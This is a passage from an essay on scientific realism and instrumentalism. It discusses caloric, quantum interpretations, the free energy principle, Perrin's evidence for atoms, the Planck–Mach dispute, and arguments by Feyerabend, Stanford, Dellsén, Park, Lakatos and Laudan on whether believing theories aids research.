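If g is a single cause, genes and upbringing should affect scores on the separate tests mainly through g, whereas if g is a summary, they can affect each test separately. *Evidence that Phenotypic is Both Formative and Reflective* (2025) compared these possibilities in four large samples with genetic information and, as its title indicates, found support for both. This hardly resolves the matter, but the comparison addresses a question that correlations between test scores alone could not answer.

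### Caloric, a fluid that does not exist

Around 1800 many scientists wrongly thought that heat was a weightless fluid, caloric, whose particles repelled one another and were attracted to ordinary matter. Antoine Lavoisier included it in his list of chemical elements in 1789. According to the theory, a hot body contained more caloric than a cold one, and things expanded when heated because the fluid pushed their particles apart.

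The caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid that cannot be created or destroyed, gave correct numbers. When one kilogram of water at 80°C is mixed with two kilograms at 20°C, the theory implies that the hot water loses as much caloric as the cold water gains. The mixture should therefore end up at 40°C, which matches the measured temperature. Pierre-Simon Laplace used caloric to correct Newton's calculation of the speed of sound, which was about 15 percent too low. He reasoned that a sound wave compresses air too quickly for the heat to escape, which makes the air springier. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on the efficiency of heat engines while assuming that caloric passes through an engine as water passes through a mill.

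The assumption that heat is never created also led to the caloric theory's rejection. Count Rumford reported in 1798 that boring a cannon with a blunt tool produced heat for as long as the horses kept turning the machinery, far more than any fluid stored in the metal could plausibly supply. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much mechanical work it takes to produce a given amount of heat. Heat is energy in transit. Mixing hot and cold water involves no appreciable work, so the heat that leaves the hot water equals the heat that enters the cold, as it would if heat were a fluid. The prediction depended on the amount of heat staying constant, and caloric was one of several possible explanations for that.

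Philosophers still disagree about what this case proves. Stathis Psillos holds that Laplace's calculation needed only the premise that the heat has no time to escape, not the fluid, so a careful realist in 1820 could have believed the premise and reserved judgement on the rest. Hasok Chang replies that the fluid was central to how Laplace and his contemporaries explained heat, and that it is easy to call it unnecessary now, an objection that resembles Stanford's complaint about hindsight. But Rumford was already raising doubts about the fluid in particular, so it was possible to see the theory's weak point without hindsight.

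### Two unsettled cases

Quantum mechanics makes accurate predictions, but physicists still disagree about what it describes. When they fire electrons one at a time at a barrier with two slits, each electron lands at a single spot on a screen, and the spots build up into stripes. The theory represents each electron by a wavefunction, from which physicists correctly calculate the stripes. In the pilot-wave interpretation, each electron follows a definite path through one slit, steered by a real wave. In the many-worlds interpretation, only the wave exists, and every possible outcome occurs in some branch of it. Others treat the wavefunction as a tool for calculating what an observer should expect. These accounts predict the same stripes, and polls of physicists find no consensus on which is right.

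Mermin takes the last view. He points out that a wavefunction needs three dimensions for each particle, so the wavefunction of ten particles occupies a space of thirty dimensions rather than ordinary space. A believer in pilot waves has to count that space as physically real. Calculating the particles' paths gives physicists no predictions they cannot get without it, and Mermin thinks it wastes time. He concedes that calling the wavefunction a device does not remove all the discomfort about quantum mechanics. Replying to letters about his essay, he also rejected the phrase "mere calculational device" because he thought it undervalued the beauty and power of physical theories.

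Jaynes agreed that quantum states are not physical things but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Defenders of the traditional Copenhagen interpretation say that nothing determines where an individual electron lands. Jaynes accused them of the second form of the fallacy he had described, arguing that an experiment that fails to find a cause cannot show that none exists. He wanted physicists to keep looking for causes, whereas Mermin thinks such searches make their lives harder than necessary.

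The history of pilot waves is evidence against Mermin's view on this point. The physicist John Bell noticed that in David Bohm's 1952 version of the theory, a measurement in one place instantly affects particles elsewhere. He asked whether any theory of hidden causes could avoid this. In 1964 he proved that if influences are only local, and a few other assumptions hold, the correlations between distant measurements cannot exceed a certain limit. Experiments since the 1970s have found correlations above this limit. They ruled out the theories that meet all of Bell's assumptions, though they did not establish that pilot waves exist. Bell found the test by taking Bohm's theory seriously, even though it made no new predictions.

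The dispute over the free energy principle in neuroscience concerns a more recent abstraction. Karl Friston, who proposed the principle, starts from the idea that a living thing must avoid surprising states, such as being a fish out of water. It cannot calculate surprise directly, but it can reduce a related quantity:

free energy = surprise + the error in its best guess about what is causing its sensations

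Since the error is never negative, keeping free energy low also keeps surprise low. According to the principle, anything that maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings will behave as if it were keeping free energy low. The boundary is a "Markov blanket", a term the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for a set of variables in a statistical model. Once you know the values of the variables in the blanket, the variables on one side carry no further information about those on the other.

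Bruineberg, Dołęga, Dewhurst and Baltieri argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022) that Friston and his followers have changed the meaning of "Markov blanket". Pearl used the term for part of a scientist's model, which depends on the variables the scientist includes, while Friston uses it for what is supposed to be a real boundary, such as a cell membrane or an animal's senses. The meaning of "inference" has changed in the same way. A scientist can correctly predict where a ball rolling into a bowl will stop by using equations in which the ball corrects its estimate of the lowest point, even though the ball estimates nothing. If brains minimise free energy only in this sense, the free energy principle describes a way of modelling brains but doesn't establish what they do.

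Defenders of the free energy principle have given critics two different answers. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022), largely accept that the principle is a way of building models, and justify it with Jaynes's account of inference. They say it is not confused to use a map of things that themselves behave like maps of their surroundings. Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson defend realism. They accuse the critics of a "literalist fallacy", because a model that does not match its target in every detail may still describe it approximately, as a frictionless plane approximates a real slope.

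This last reply is right, since almost every model in science idealises, but it shows only that realism about the principle is possible. The critics asked whether there is evidence for it. In 2023 Isomura, Kotani, Jimbo and Friston used the principle to predict how networks of living rat neurons in a dish would reorganise as they learned to tell apart two hidden sources of stimulation. The predictions succeeded. But the method relies on a proof that the equations of a standard type of neural network can be rewritten as the minimisation of free energy. Someone using the original equations, with no mention of inference, would have made the same predictions, so the experiment does not settle the dispute, just as g does not settle the one between Spearman and Thomson.

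### Dogmatism and the case of atoms

Some scientists think that reification is dangerous as well as mistaken. In *Dogmatism and Theoretical Pluralism in Modern Cosmology*, Ribeiro and Videira define scientific dogmatism as unjustified over-confidence in a theory that comes from equating the theory with the thing it describes, often unconsciously. Cosmologists are vulnerable to this because they use the word "universe" for both, so Ribeiro and Videira write "Universe" for the thing itself and "universe" for a model of it. A cosmologist who confuses the two will see a rival model as contradicting nature itself and may refuse to consider it.

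They support the diagnosis with complaints that cosmologists and astronomers have made about their colleagues since the 1930s, but admit that these do not show how common the attitude is. Their definition also assumes, without testing it, that the over-confidence comes from confusing the model with reality. A cosmologist could instead be over-confident because of a career spent on one model, or because everyone nearby agrees. As a remedy, they propose accepting that nature itself is unknowable and that every theory is only a representation. This goes well beyond fallibilism, which allows that a theory may be true.

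Ribeiro and Videira draw on the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who defended atoms against Wilhelm Ostwald and Georg Helm in the 1890s. Atoms had been useful in chemistry for most of a century, but a chemist could explain why 2 grams of hydrogen always combine with 16 grams of oxygen to form water by citing fixed combining weights, and could treat atoms as a bookkeeping device. Ernst Mach regarded atoms as an aid to thought that physicists should not mistake for something behind the phenomena. Ostwald wanted to drop them and rebuild physics on energy. Boltzmann answered that atoms were one possible picture among others, but too fruitful to give up. The critics who most feared mistaking a model for reality were therefore the ones trying to close off a line of research, and they were wrong about whether atoms exist.

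Treating atoms as real made it possible to ask how many there are. An accounting device has no definite number of parts, but if hydrogen consists of molecules, then 2 grams of it contain some particular number of them, which is now called Avogadro's number. In 1905 Einstein showed how to find it with a microscope. Small grains suspended in water jiggle constantly, an effect known as Brownian motion. If the cause is molecules striking the grains from all sides, the average squared distance that a grain moves along one direction in a time t should be:

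average of x² = RTt ÷ (3πηaN)

Here T is the temperature, η is the viscosity of the liquid, a is the radius of the grain, R is a constant known from experiments on gases, and N is Avogadro's number. Experimenters can measure everything except N. A grain a thousandth of a millimetre across should typically move about seven thousandths of a millimetre in a minute. If molecules were a hundred times more numerous and correspondingly lighter, the grain would move a tenth as far.

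From 1908, the French physicist Jean Perrin estimated Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole, by measuring the Brownian motion of grains of gamboge, a tree resin. He got a separate value by counting how the grains thinned out with height in a drop of water, as air thins out up a mountain. His 1913 book *Les Atomes* listed thirteen values, drawn from the viscosity of gases, Brownian motion, the scattering of light (including the blue of the sky), the radiation of hot bodies, the electric charge on droplets, and radioactivity. All fell between about 6.0 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

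This agreement is strong evidence because the methods are independent. A mistake in the theory of viscosity could spoil one value, but it would not make the value calculated from the blue of the sky match it. Perrin's four values from Brownian motion do share some assumptions, so it is safer to count the six kinds of phenomenon than the thirteen results. Suppose, generously, that if molecules did not exist, each of the other five kinds would have had a one in ten chance of giving a value in the same range as the first. The chance that all five would do so is then one in 100,000.

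Ostwald changed his mind before the list was complete. In the preface to a new edition of his chemistry textbook, dated November 1908, he wrote that experiments had now proved that matter is made of discrete particles. He cited experiments that counted electrically charged particles in gases and others, including Perrin's, that showed Brownian motion agreed with the predictions of molecular theory. Mach never clearly accepted this conclusion.

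Not every philosopher accepts Perrin's evidence for molecules as a victory for realism. Van Fraassen argues that Perrin made molecular theory a better empirical theory by connecting its quantities to measurements that agree with one another, and that belief in molecules remains optional. This view is consistent, but it does not explain why the measurements agree, and anyone content with it should be equally agnostic about everything else too small to see. Perrin's evidence established that matter is made of discrete particles and roughly how many there are in a given amount, but it did not prove atomic theory as a whole. The idea that atoms are indivisible was already failing, and the account of what goes on inside them changed completely over the next twenty years.

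### Manipulating things nobody can see

Ian Hacking, in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), proposed that scientists are entitled to believe in something once they can use it as a tool. He said he came to this view after talking with a physicist who was looking for fractions of an electron's charge on a tiny niobium ball. The physicist told him that they changed the ball's charge by spraying it with electrons or with positrons, their positively charged counterparts. "If you can spray them then they are real," Hacking concluded. Engineers build devices that use electrons' charge and spin to investigate other things, and they can do so while disagreeing about what an electron fundamentally is. Chakravartty's test for which properties to believe in rests on the same idea.

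Caloric shows why the manipulation has to use properties specific to the supposed entity. An engineer in 1820 could have claimed to manipulate caloric by moving it from a boiler to a condenser, but this used only the fact that hot things warm cold ones, which any theory of heat would allow. Nobody ever used the self-repulsion of caloric's particles, or any other property peculiar to the fluid, to produce an effect that rival theories could not explain.

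The same standard is useful for g. If a single cause lies behind test scores, something that changes it should shift scores on all the tests, and most on those with the highest loadings. Something that changes a few of Thomson's elements should shift scores only on the tests that draw on them. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) came close to this comparison with 1,091 of the Scots whom Deary's team had followed into old age. After allowing for scores at age 11, they found that people with more schooling did better on particular tests, with no sign that the benefit passed through g, and Thomson would have expected something like this. But a believer in g can answer that schooling teaches skills without changing g, and nobody had assigned these people to more or less schooling, so the result is suggestive at best. Researchers have not yet found a way to change g without changing anything else.

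Manipulation also cannot be the only grounds for believing that something exists, since that would exclude most of astronomy. Hacking accepted this consequence and doubted whether black holes exist, because nobody can manipulate one. For distant objects, the kind of agreement that Perrin found is a better guide. Astronomers tracked stars circling an invisible object at the centre of our galaxy and calculated from their orbits that it has a mass of about four million suns. In 2022 the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio dishes, produced an image of the same object, showing a ring of light of the size that general relativity predicts for a black hole of that mass.

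## Whether believing a theory true makes for better research

Perrin's measurements gave scientists a reason to believe in molecules by providing evidence that they exist. Some physicists and philosophers have offered a different kind of reason, that scientists who take their theories to describe reality do better research. This could be true even if many of those theories are false, since a false belief can lead people to do useful work.

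### Planck's quarrel with Mach

On 9 December 1908, a month after Ostwald conceded that matter consists of particles, the German physicist Max Planck gave a lecture at the University of Leiden. In the lecture, which appears in his *Vorträge und Erinnerungen* (1949), he asked whether the physicist's picture of the world is a convenient but basically arbitrary creation of the mind or reflects processes independent of us. He thought it reflects real processes. His main opponent was Ernst Mach, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Mach*, held that scientific laws summarize experience efficiently and do not reveal hidden essences.

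Planck said that atoms are as real as planets. Elek, in *Zur Geschichte der Beziehungen zwischen Physik und Philosophie*, quotes Planck comparing the mass of a hydrogen atom, 1.6 × 10⁻²⁴ grams, with the mass of the moon, 7 × 10²⁵ grams. Neither can be weighed directly, but Planck regarded both figures as the same kind of knowledge.

Planck said that an unshakable belief "in the reality of their world picture" steeled Copernicus, Kepler and Newton in their struggle against tradition and authority. He thought a wish to summarize observations economically would never have sustained them. He feared that if physicists made Mach's principle of economy central to their thinking, it would cripple the imagination of such people and hold back science. In a 1910 reply to Mach, quoted in *Should Scientists Embrace Scientific Realism or Antirealism?* (Park, 2018), he wrote more bluntly that a physicist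 who wants to promote science "has to be a realist, not an economizer".

Park contrasts this with Mach's remark that anyone who "knows only one view or one form of a view" will believe that no other can replace it, and "neither doubts nor tests". The remark comes from Mach's *History and Root of the Principle of the Conservation of Energy* (1911), first published in German in 1872, so it was not an answer to Planck. Mach was recommending the history of science. Guzzardi's *Holding the Hand of History* quotes a summary of that history's lesson, that theories are "perennially under revision". Mach's complaint was about people who know of no alternatives, so it may apply to an instrumentalist who has learned only one method of calculation and need not apply to a realist who has studied the history of astronomy.

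Mach's actual reply, in 1910, was angrier. Elek reports that Mach compared accepting the atomic theory to religious faith. He said that if physicists had to believe in atoms, he would rather stop being called a physicist and keep his freedom of thought.

### How good Planck's evidence is

Planck bases his argument on a list of great physicists who, he says, had faith in their world pictures, but historians disagree about what Newton believed about gravity. Planck also picked only people who succeeded. Others had just as much faith in world pictures that failed, so we can't conclude from the list that faith improves anyone's chances of success.

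In *Modern Science and Its Philosophy*, the physicist and philosopher Philipp Frank offered James Clerk Maxwell as a counterexample to the claim that every great physicist needs to be a realist. Maxwell introduced his 1855 work on electric and magnetic lines of force with an account of physical theories that Frank considered entirely in Mach's spirit. Maxwell was clearly imaginative, and Frank thought he theorized more freely because he valued the theory little compared with the phenomena. This one case can refute the claim, but it leaves open whether most great physicists do better as realists.

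Frank also conceded that Mach's philosophy appeals to physicists who describe phenomena well but construct theories poorly, because it lets them feel superior to more imaginative colleagues. But he thought these physicists had lacked imagination to begin with. If he was right, instrumentalists could have a worse record on average than realists even if instrumentalism had harmed none of them, which complicates any comparison of the two groups.

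Planck's own career does not fit his argument well. In 1900 he introduced the quantum, the idea that matter absorbs and emits radiation energy in fixed portions. In a letter of 1931 he called this step an act of desperation and the quantum a purely formal assumption to which he had not given much thought. He said he had been ready to sacrifice any of his earlier convictions about physics except the two laws of thermodynamics. So he did hold firmly to those laws, but he made his most important discovery with an idea that he did not yet take to describe reality.

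Planck also thought that physics needed caution. Earlier in the Leiden lecture he had distinguished a bold method, which puts one idea at the centre of the whole picture, from a modest one, which includes only what experience has made secure. He said that the two complement each other and that physics needs both. Albert Einstein thought Planck and Mach were closer than they seemed. In a letter to Mach in August 1909, he wrote that Mach had influenced younger physicists so much that physicists of a few decades earlier would have called even Planck a "Machist".

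The French physicist Pierre Duhem, whose ideas were similar to Mach's, agreed that researchers need faith of some kind. In a passage quoted by Frank, he compared the researcher to a sower who cannot know what the harvest will be worth and who "must have faith in the fruitfulness of the seed". A researcher can believe that the work will be fruitful without believing that the theory is true.

### Realism as a reason to do the work

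Planck later explained more fully what he meant by faith, in a conversation that the Vatican Observatory (2017) reproduces. He described Kepler's life of poverty and disappointment, including his mother's trial for witchcraft, and said that Kepler's energy came from a profound faith in "the existence of a definite plan" behind creation. Planck added that Tycho Brahe had the same observations but, without that faith, remained only a researcher.

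The comparison is weak because Kepler was also a far better mathematician and outlived Brahe by 29 years. It is also about faith in an orderly universe, which is different from belief in a theory. Kepler spent years fitting a circular orbit to Mars and abandoned it over a discrepancy of 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. His faith in an orderly universe made it easier to give up a particular theory, since he might have tolerated such a small error if he had not been sure that the planets follow exact laws.

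In *Maxwell's Influence on the Evolution of the Idea of Physical Reality* (1931), Einstein called belief in an external world, independent of the person perceiving it, the basis of all natural science, but he also said that our notions of physical reality can never be final. The philosopher Arthur Fine, in *The Shaky Game* (1986), called Einstein's attitude "motivational realism". Fine read Einstein's talk of reality as expressing a conviction that sustained him in his work and made it seem worth doing, more than as a doctrine about how theories correspond to the world.

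Fine based this reading on Einstein's writings, so it is evidence about how one exceptional physicist described himself. If the reading is correct, though, this sort of motivational realism doesn't require attachment to any theory, although Planck conflated the two. A person can get a sense of purpose from the thought that there is a real world to discover and still regard every current theory, including their own, as a temporary attempt to describe it.

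Van Fraassen answers arguments from motivation by distinguishing the aim of science from the aims of scientists. In *The Scientific Image* he compares science to chess, where the aim is checkmate even if the players want fame or money. Likewise, a physicist's desire to know the truth about electrons would not make truth the aim of physics. Van Fraassen accepts that scientists may have to immerse themselves in a theory's picture of the world, and talk and think in its terms, but says they can do this while suspending judgement about whether the picture is true.

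This is a good defence of constructive empiricism, but it doesn't answer Planck's practical question. If people who play for glory won more games, a chess club that wanted to win would recruit them, and the rules of chess would be no argument against doing so. Van Fraassen offers no evidence on the psychological questions of whether scientists can immerse themselves in a theory for decades without coming to believe it and, if they can, whether they work as well as those who do believe it.

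### When theories contradict each other

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend defended realism in the late 1950s and 1960s because he thought it stimulates inquiry. One of his examples was the conflict between Copernicus's astronomy and the physics of the time. If the earth turns once a day, the ground in northern Italy moves east at more than 300 metres per second. According to Aristotelian physics, a stone that takes three seconds to fall from a tower should then land about a kilometre to the west, but it lands at the foot of the tower. An instrumentalist could ignore the problem by treating Copernicus's theory as a device for computing the positions of planets, which does not have to agree with a theory of falling stones. Someone who thought that the earth really moves had to find out what was wrong, and Galileo's answer, that the stone shares the earth's motion as it falls, became part of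 a new physics.

Feyerabend concluded that realism is preferable because it makes theories compete. His other famous example was Brownian motion, which is a tiny exception to the second law of thermodynamics in its strict form, since the heat of the water keeps moving the grains suspended in it. Microscopists had been watching it since the 1820s, but they could not show that it was an exception until physicists developed the rival molecular theory and worked out what to measure. This case shows convincingly that a second theory can expose the faults of the first. It gives less support to realism, because physicists needed somebody to develop the molecular theory in detail, and a person can do that without believing it.

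Darrell Rowbottom, a philosopher who defends a form of instrumentalism, looks at the same situation from the side of the established theory. Realists who believe that theory have to regard any new theory that contradicts it as probably false, which is a reason to drop the newcomer or to alter it until it agrees. If the theories cannot both be true, then:

P(new theory is true) ≤ 1 − P(established theory is true)

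A scientist who gives the established theory a 0.95 probability of being true can give its rival at most 0.05. But the scientist can judge both theories very useful, because two theories can contradict each other and both work. Nuclear physicists treat the nucleus as a drop of liquid to explain how it splits, and as a set of nearly independent particles arranged in shells to explain why certain nuclei are especially stable.

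A realist can reply that the inequality applies to strict truth, and that theories that contradict each other can both be approximately true, as Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity arguably are. A realist can also reply that a probability of 0.05 can be enough to make a theory worth pursuing. These replies weaken Rowbottom's argument but don't defeat it, because a realist deciding what to work on still has a reason that an instrumentalist lacks for not pursuing the new theory.

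Feyerabend and Rowbottom reach opposite conclusions largely because the realists they imagine believe different theories. In 1610, someone who believed Aristotle's physics had reason to dismiss Copernicus, while someone who believed Copernicus had reason to rebuild physics. Taking theories literally makes a contradiction between them matter more, but this helps the new theory only if someone already believes it.

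### Whether realists should pay for rivals

In *Catastrophism, Uniformitarianism, and a Scientific Realism Debate That Makes a Difference*, Kyle Stanford argues that how much we should worry about conservatism in science depends on whether we are realists. He reasons that realists should doubt that there is a better theory without the central claims of the current one, so they have less reason than anti-realists to fund a search for a radically different one. He writes that realists "can afford to be cavalier or even enthusiastic" about signs that science is becoming more conservative.

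In *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?*, Dellsén applies this to dark matter. If general relativity is right on large scales, about 27 percent of the mass and energy in the universe must be matter that nobody can see. Most astrophysicists work within a model that includes dark matter and has made many correct predictions. A few instead develop theories such as Modified Newtonian Dynamics, which changes the laws of motion and gravity to try to do without dark matter. If Stanford is right, a funding agency run by people who believe in dark matter has less reason to support work on these alternatives.

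Dellsén accepts that realists should be less hopeful about such a search, but denies that they should value it less. The value of a search depends on what each outcome is worth as well as on how likely it is:

expected value = chance of success × value of success + chance of failure × value of failure

He argues that success is worth more to realists, because they will think the new theory more likely to be approximately true. This could cancel out their pessimism. Suppose, for example, that each side would be as confident in a well-tested new theory as it is in the current one, and that a search has a one in four chance of finding a better theory if there is one.

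| | Realist | Anti-realist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a better, radically different theory exists | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the search finds it | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that the theory it finds is approximately true | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of ending up with an approximately true new theory | 4% | 4% |

If only truth matters, success adds the same amount to the value of the search for the realist and the anti-realist. But a new theory that predicts better is worth having even if it is false. If truth is worth 100 points and better prediction 50, the realist's expected gain from success is 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 points and the anti-realist's is 4 + 10 = 14, where the first number in each sum comes from truth and the second from prediction. Dellsén is right that Stanford's conclusion does not follow automatically, but it may still hold for people who care a good deal about prediction, presumably including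 most funding agencies.

Dellsén also argues that a failed search is worth more to realists, because it confirms the current theory more strongly for them. Whether it does depends on how good each side thinks scientists are at searching. With the figures above, and assuming that the current theory is right if no better one exists, failure would raise the realist's confidence in it from 80 to 84 percent and the anti-realist's from 20 to 25, a slightly larger gain. But the realist might expect a search to find a better theory half the time when one exists, while the anti-realist, impressed by what Darwin and Galton overlooked, expects it to succeed one time in ten. Failure would then raise the realist's confidence from 80 to 89 percent and the anti-realist's only from 20 to 22.

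With these last figures, the realist is also more hopeful, giving the search a 10 percent chance of success (half of 20 percent), while the anti-realist gives it 8 percent (a tenth of 80 percent). Someone can think that current theories are probably wrong and still consider the search for replacements unlikely to succeed. Stanford's argument about unconceived alternatives could lead a person to that view, since he stresses how bad scientists are at thinking of them.

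Stanford presents evidence in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015) that science has become more conservative. Gentleman amateurs could follow any idea they liked, whereas modern scientists usually have to persuade a panel of peers before they can begin. The growth of large research groups has made young scientists more dependent on senior ones. The median age at which researchers with doctorates won their first major grant from the US National Institutes of Health rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Researchers under 40 received more than half of the institutes' competitive awards in 1980 but fewer than 17 percent in 2003. Stanford also cites an experiment in which reviewers rated fictitious studies of conventional medical treatments above studies of unorthodox ones, even though the evidence was equally strong.

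These are good reasons to worry about grant systems, but we can learn little from them about belief. Nobody asked the reviewers or the applicants whether they were realists. The head of a laboratory with ten salaries to pay will prefer a safe project whether or not they think electrons exist. The rise in age could come from longer training and stiffer competition for jobs. Reviewers may have marked down the unorthodox treatments because they thought them unlikely to work, and an instrumentalist could think that as easily as a realist. The US National Science Foundation and the European Research Council have set up schemes for high-risk research without taking a position on realism.

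In later work, Stanford himself describes a "Middle Path" that some realists and some instrumentalists share. Both expect theories to keep changing as deeply as they have in the past, a view he calls uniformitarianism after the nineteenth-century geologists who thought that the forces shaping the earth had always been much the same. If a realist can expect this, the label "realist" is a poor guide to how much upheaval someone expects, and that expectation is what should affect funding.

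### What each side gains from a revolution

Park compares what realists and anti-realists lose and gain when a new theory replaces an old one. Suppose realists believe successful theories are true, while anti-realists believe only that they are empirically adequate. In a scientific revolution, realists lose a large belief but gain a theory that is closer to the truth and predicts better. Anti-realists lose a smaller belief and gain only the better predictions. Park thinks the choice between these outcomes is a matter of taste. If both sides claim only approximate success for their theories, neither has to give anything up, and realists gain more. Park also finds no clear winner between realists who believe theories true and instrumentalists who find them useful. Park concludes that Mach overlooked what realists gain from revolutions, that Planck overlooked what instrumentalists gain, and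 that the comparison does not decide between them.

Weighing gains against losses in this way shows what a perfectly reasonable person might welcome, whereas Planck and Mach disagreed about how actual physicists behave. If people mind losing a belief more than they enjoy gaining one of equal size, then those who stand to "lose a lot and gain a lot" are likely to resist revolutions. Park also assumes that there will be more revolutions and that new theories are closer to the truth than old ones, and says that the thesis depends on both assumptions. Many anti-realists reject the second, and Park has argued against the first elsewhere.

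Park tries to break the tie by appealing to explanation. If a physicist explains a stone's mass by its interaction with the Higgs field, then adds that they do not believe in that interaction, the statement sounds absurd in the same way as "It is raining, but I don't believe it". Philosophers call this oddity Moore's paradox. Park infers that anti-realists cannot use theories to explain anything, or to predict anything unobservable, and so have fewer ways to make progress.

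The example is poor physics, because most of a stone's mass comes from the energy of the particles and forces inside its protons and neutrons, and would remain without the Higgs field. A more serious weakness is that Moore's paradox only makes a sentence odd to assert, and an agnostic can avoid it by adding "according to the standard model". Such a physicist could still calculate how often a Higgs particle should decay into two photons, help to build a detector and recognise the result. Park would have to show that the agnostic does some of this work worse.

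In *How to Foster Scientists' Creativity*, Park argues from a thought experiment about Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian physician in Vienna. From 1846 Semmelweis investigated why about 10 percent of the mothers in one maternity division of his hospital were dying of childbed fever, compared with about 2 percent in the other. According to Park, he tested and rejected five explanations before reaching a sixth, that medical students were carrying material from corpses on their hands. After he made the students wash their hands, the death rate fell to about 2 percent. Park argues that a pessimist, who expects every theory to turn out false, would have given up after the fifth failure, while a realist would have kept going in the hope of finding the truth and an instrumentalist in the hope of finding something that worked.

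The pessimist in this story is not much like the philosophers who defend the pessimistic induction. They argue that successful theories eventually give way to more successful ones, which is a reason to expect further work to produce better theories. Someone with their view could have tested a sixth explanation as eagerly as anyone, and the deaths of mothers gave Semmelweis reason enough to keep looking, whatever his philosophy of science. Park reports no measurements of scientists' creativity, so the thought experiment shows at most what would be reasonable for each character to do.

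Park's best argument is that realists would want to find an undiscovered theory that makes the same predictions as the accepted one, since it might be closer to the truth. Instrumentalists, Park says, would not bother, because it could not be more successful. The history of pilot waves supports this, since Bell found his test of local hidden causes by taking pilot-wave theory seriously, even though it made no new predictions.

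But instrumentalists have a reason to look for such theories too. In *The Character of Physical Law* (1965), the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that theories with identical consequences can suggest very different changes to someone trying to improve them. He said that every good theoretical physicist knows six or seven ways of representing the same physics and keeps them all in mind, hoping that they will give different ideas about what to guess next. Such a physicist cannot believe them all, at least where they disagree about what exists, and can get ideas from them without believing any.

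## Whether persistence with a theory requires belief in it

Feynman's theorist needs a theory only for long enough to get an idea from it. Developing a theory can take decades, and for part of that time the evidence may seem to be against it. In 1815 the English physician William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine did not fit, because chemists kept finding a weight of about 35.5. A century later physicists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, weighing about 35 and 37 units, with roughly three of the lighter kind to each of the heavier:

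0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 = 35.5

The chemists had measured correctly but wrongly assumed that pure chlorine contains only one kind of atom. Prout's idea was closer to the truth than their evidence suggested.

The Belgian chemist Jean Stas began his research almost certain that Prout was right, but by 1860 his own measurements had convinced him that the idea was an illusion. Stas was reasonable to change his mind, which is a problem for the view that belief keeps scientists working on young theories. Belief should follow the evidence, so it should fade just when a theory in temporary trouble most needs further work.

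### Passion, dogma and a protected core

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that science depends on intellectual passion. He thought this passion guides scientists' judgment of which facts deserve attention, keeps them searching for discoveries that nobody can yet show exist, and drives them to win over opponents. Polanyi was also a fallibilist. He wanted to hold firmly to what he believed "even though I know that it might conceivably be false".

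Polanyi's own career only partly supports his view. As a young man he proposed a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. Albert Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber dismissed it because the physics of the time seemed to rule out the force it required. Around 1930, quantum mechanics accounted for such a force. Polanyi later wrote that if he had known more physics, he would never have thought of the theory or tried so hard to verify it. By his own account, his ignorance of the objections protected the theory at first.

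Science students learn one established way of solving problems and hear little about alternatives. In a 1963 paper, "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research", the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that the resulting commitment, which he called quasi-dogmatic, was useful. Researchers who take the basics for granted can spend years on details that nobody would otherwise bother with. They also know what to expect precisely enough to notice when something goes wrong. In 1895, for example, Wilhelm Röntgen saw a screen glowing in his laboratory when nothing he knew of could have reached it, and he discovered X-rays by finding out why.

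Karl Popper disliked Kuhn's picture of science, but in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, a 1970 essay collection, he conceded that "the dogmatic scientist has an important role to play". He argued that people who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are.

In the same volume Imre Lakatos proposed a rule for how long to persist with a theory. He divided a research programme into a hard core of central claims and a surrounding belt of other assumptions. When a prediction fails, researchers change something in the belt and leave the core alone. They may do this while the programme is progressive, meaning that the changes lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true. The astronomers who explained the orbit of Uranus by supposing an unseen planet followed this rule, because they predicted Neptune. If researchers only explain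 away each failure after it has happened, the programme is degenerating. Lakatos later allowed that someone could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, provided they admitted how badly it was doing. Feyerabend complained that a rule this lenient forbids nothing.

Polanyi is the only one of the four who makes emotion essential, because he was explaining what drives scientists, while the others were mainly explaining what science gains when somebody persists. Kuhn wrote of commitment and belief, but the benefits he described come from training and precise expectations. A physicist who used the standard theory without believing it would have found the glowing screen just as strange. Popper cannot have meant that his dogmatists must believe their theories, since he thought scientists should not. Lakatos treated protecting the core as a decision about method, which a scientist can make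 even if the theory has only a one in ten chance of being true. Polanyi could still be right that hardly anyone would stick to such a decision for twenty years without passion.

### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance, which is a policy that people can choose. On his distinction, scientists can persist with a theory by accepting it without believing it. According to *Is Scientific Theory Commitment Doxastic or Practical*, Cohen thought they would do better this way, because belief might make them slower to change their minds when new evidence or a better theory appeared.

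People can stick to a course of action without believing the assumption behind it. *Cognitive attitudes and values in science* gives the example of a rescue team that decides to go on searching a collapsed mine for trapped workers. The rescuers may have no good reason to believe that anyone is alive, but they act on that assumption because so much depends on it, and they badly want it to be true. If scientists are at all like them, hope could keep them working on an improbable theory after they have stopped believing it.

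Van Fraassen's version of acceptance is less suitable for theories in trouble, because it includes the belief that a theory is right about everything observable. A chemist in 1850 who knew the atomic weight of chlorine could not believe that Prout's hypothesis, combined with the standard assumptions about pure elements, was right about everything observable. At most, the chemist could bet that someone would eventually find the faulty assumption.

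In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished the context of acceptance, in which scientists decide which theories to rely on, from the context of pursuit, in which they decide what to work on. He advised them to accept whichever approach has solved the most problems and to pursue whichever is solving them fastest. Suppose an old approach has solved 200 problems and is solving two more a year, while a new one has solved 15 and is solving six a year. An engineer should use the old one, but an ambitious student has good reason to work on the new one. The same person can rely on the old approach while working on the new one, even if the two contradict each other.

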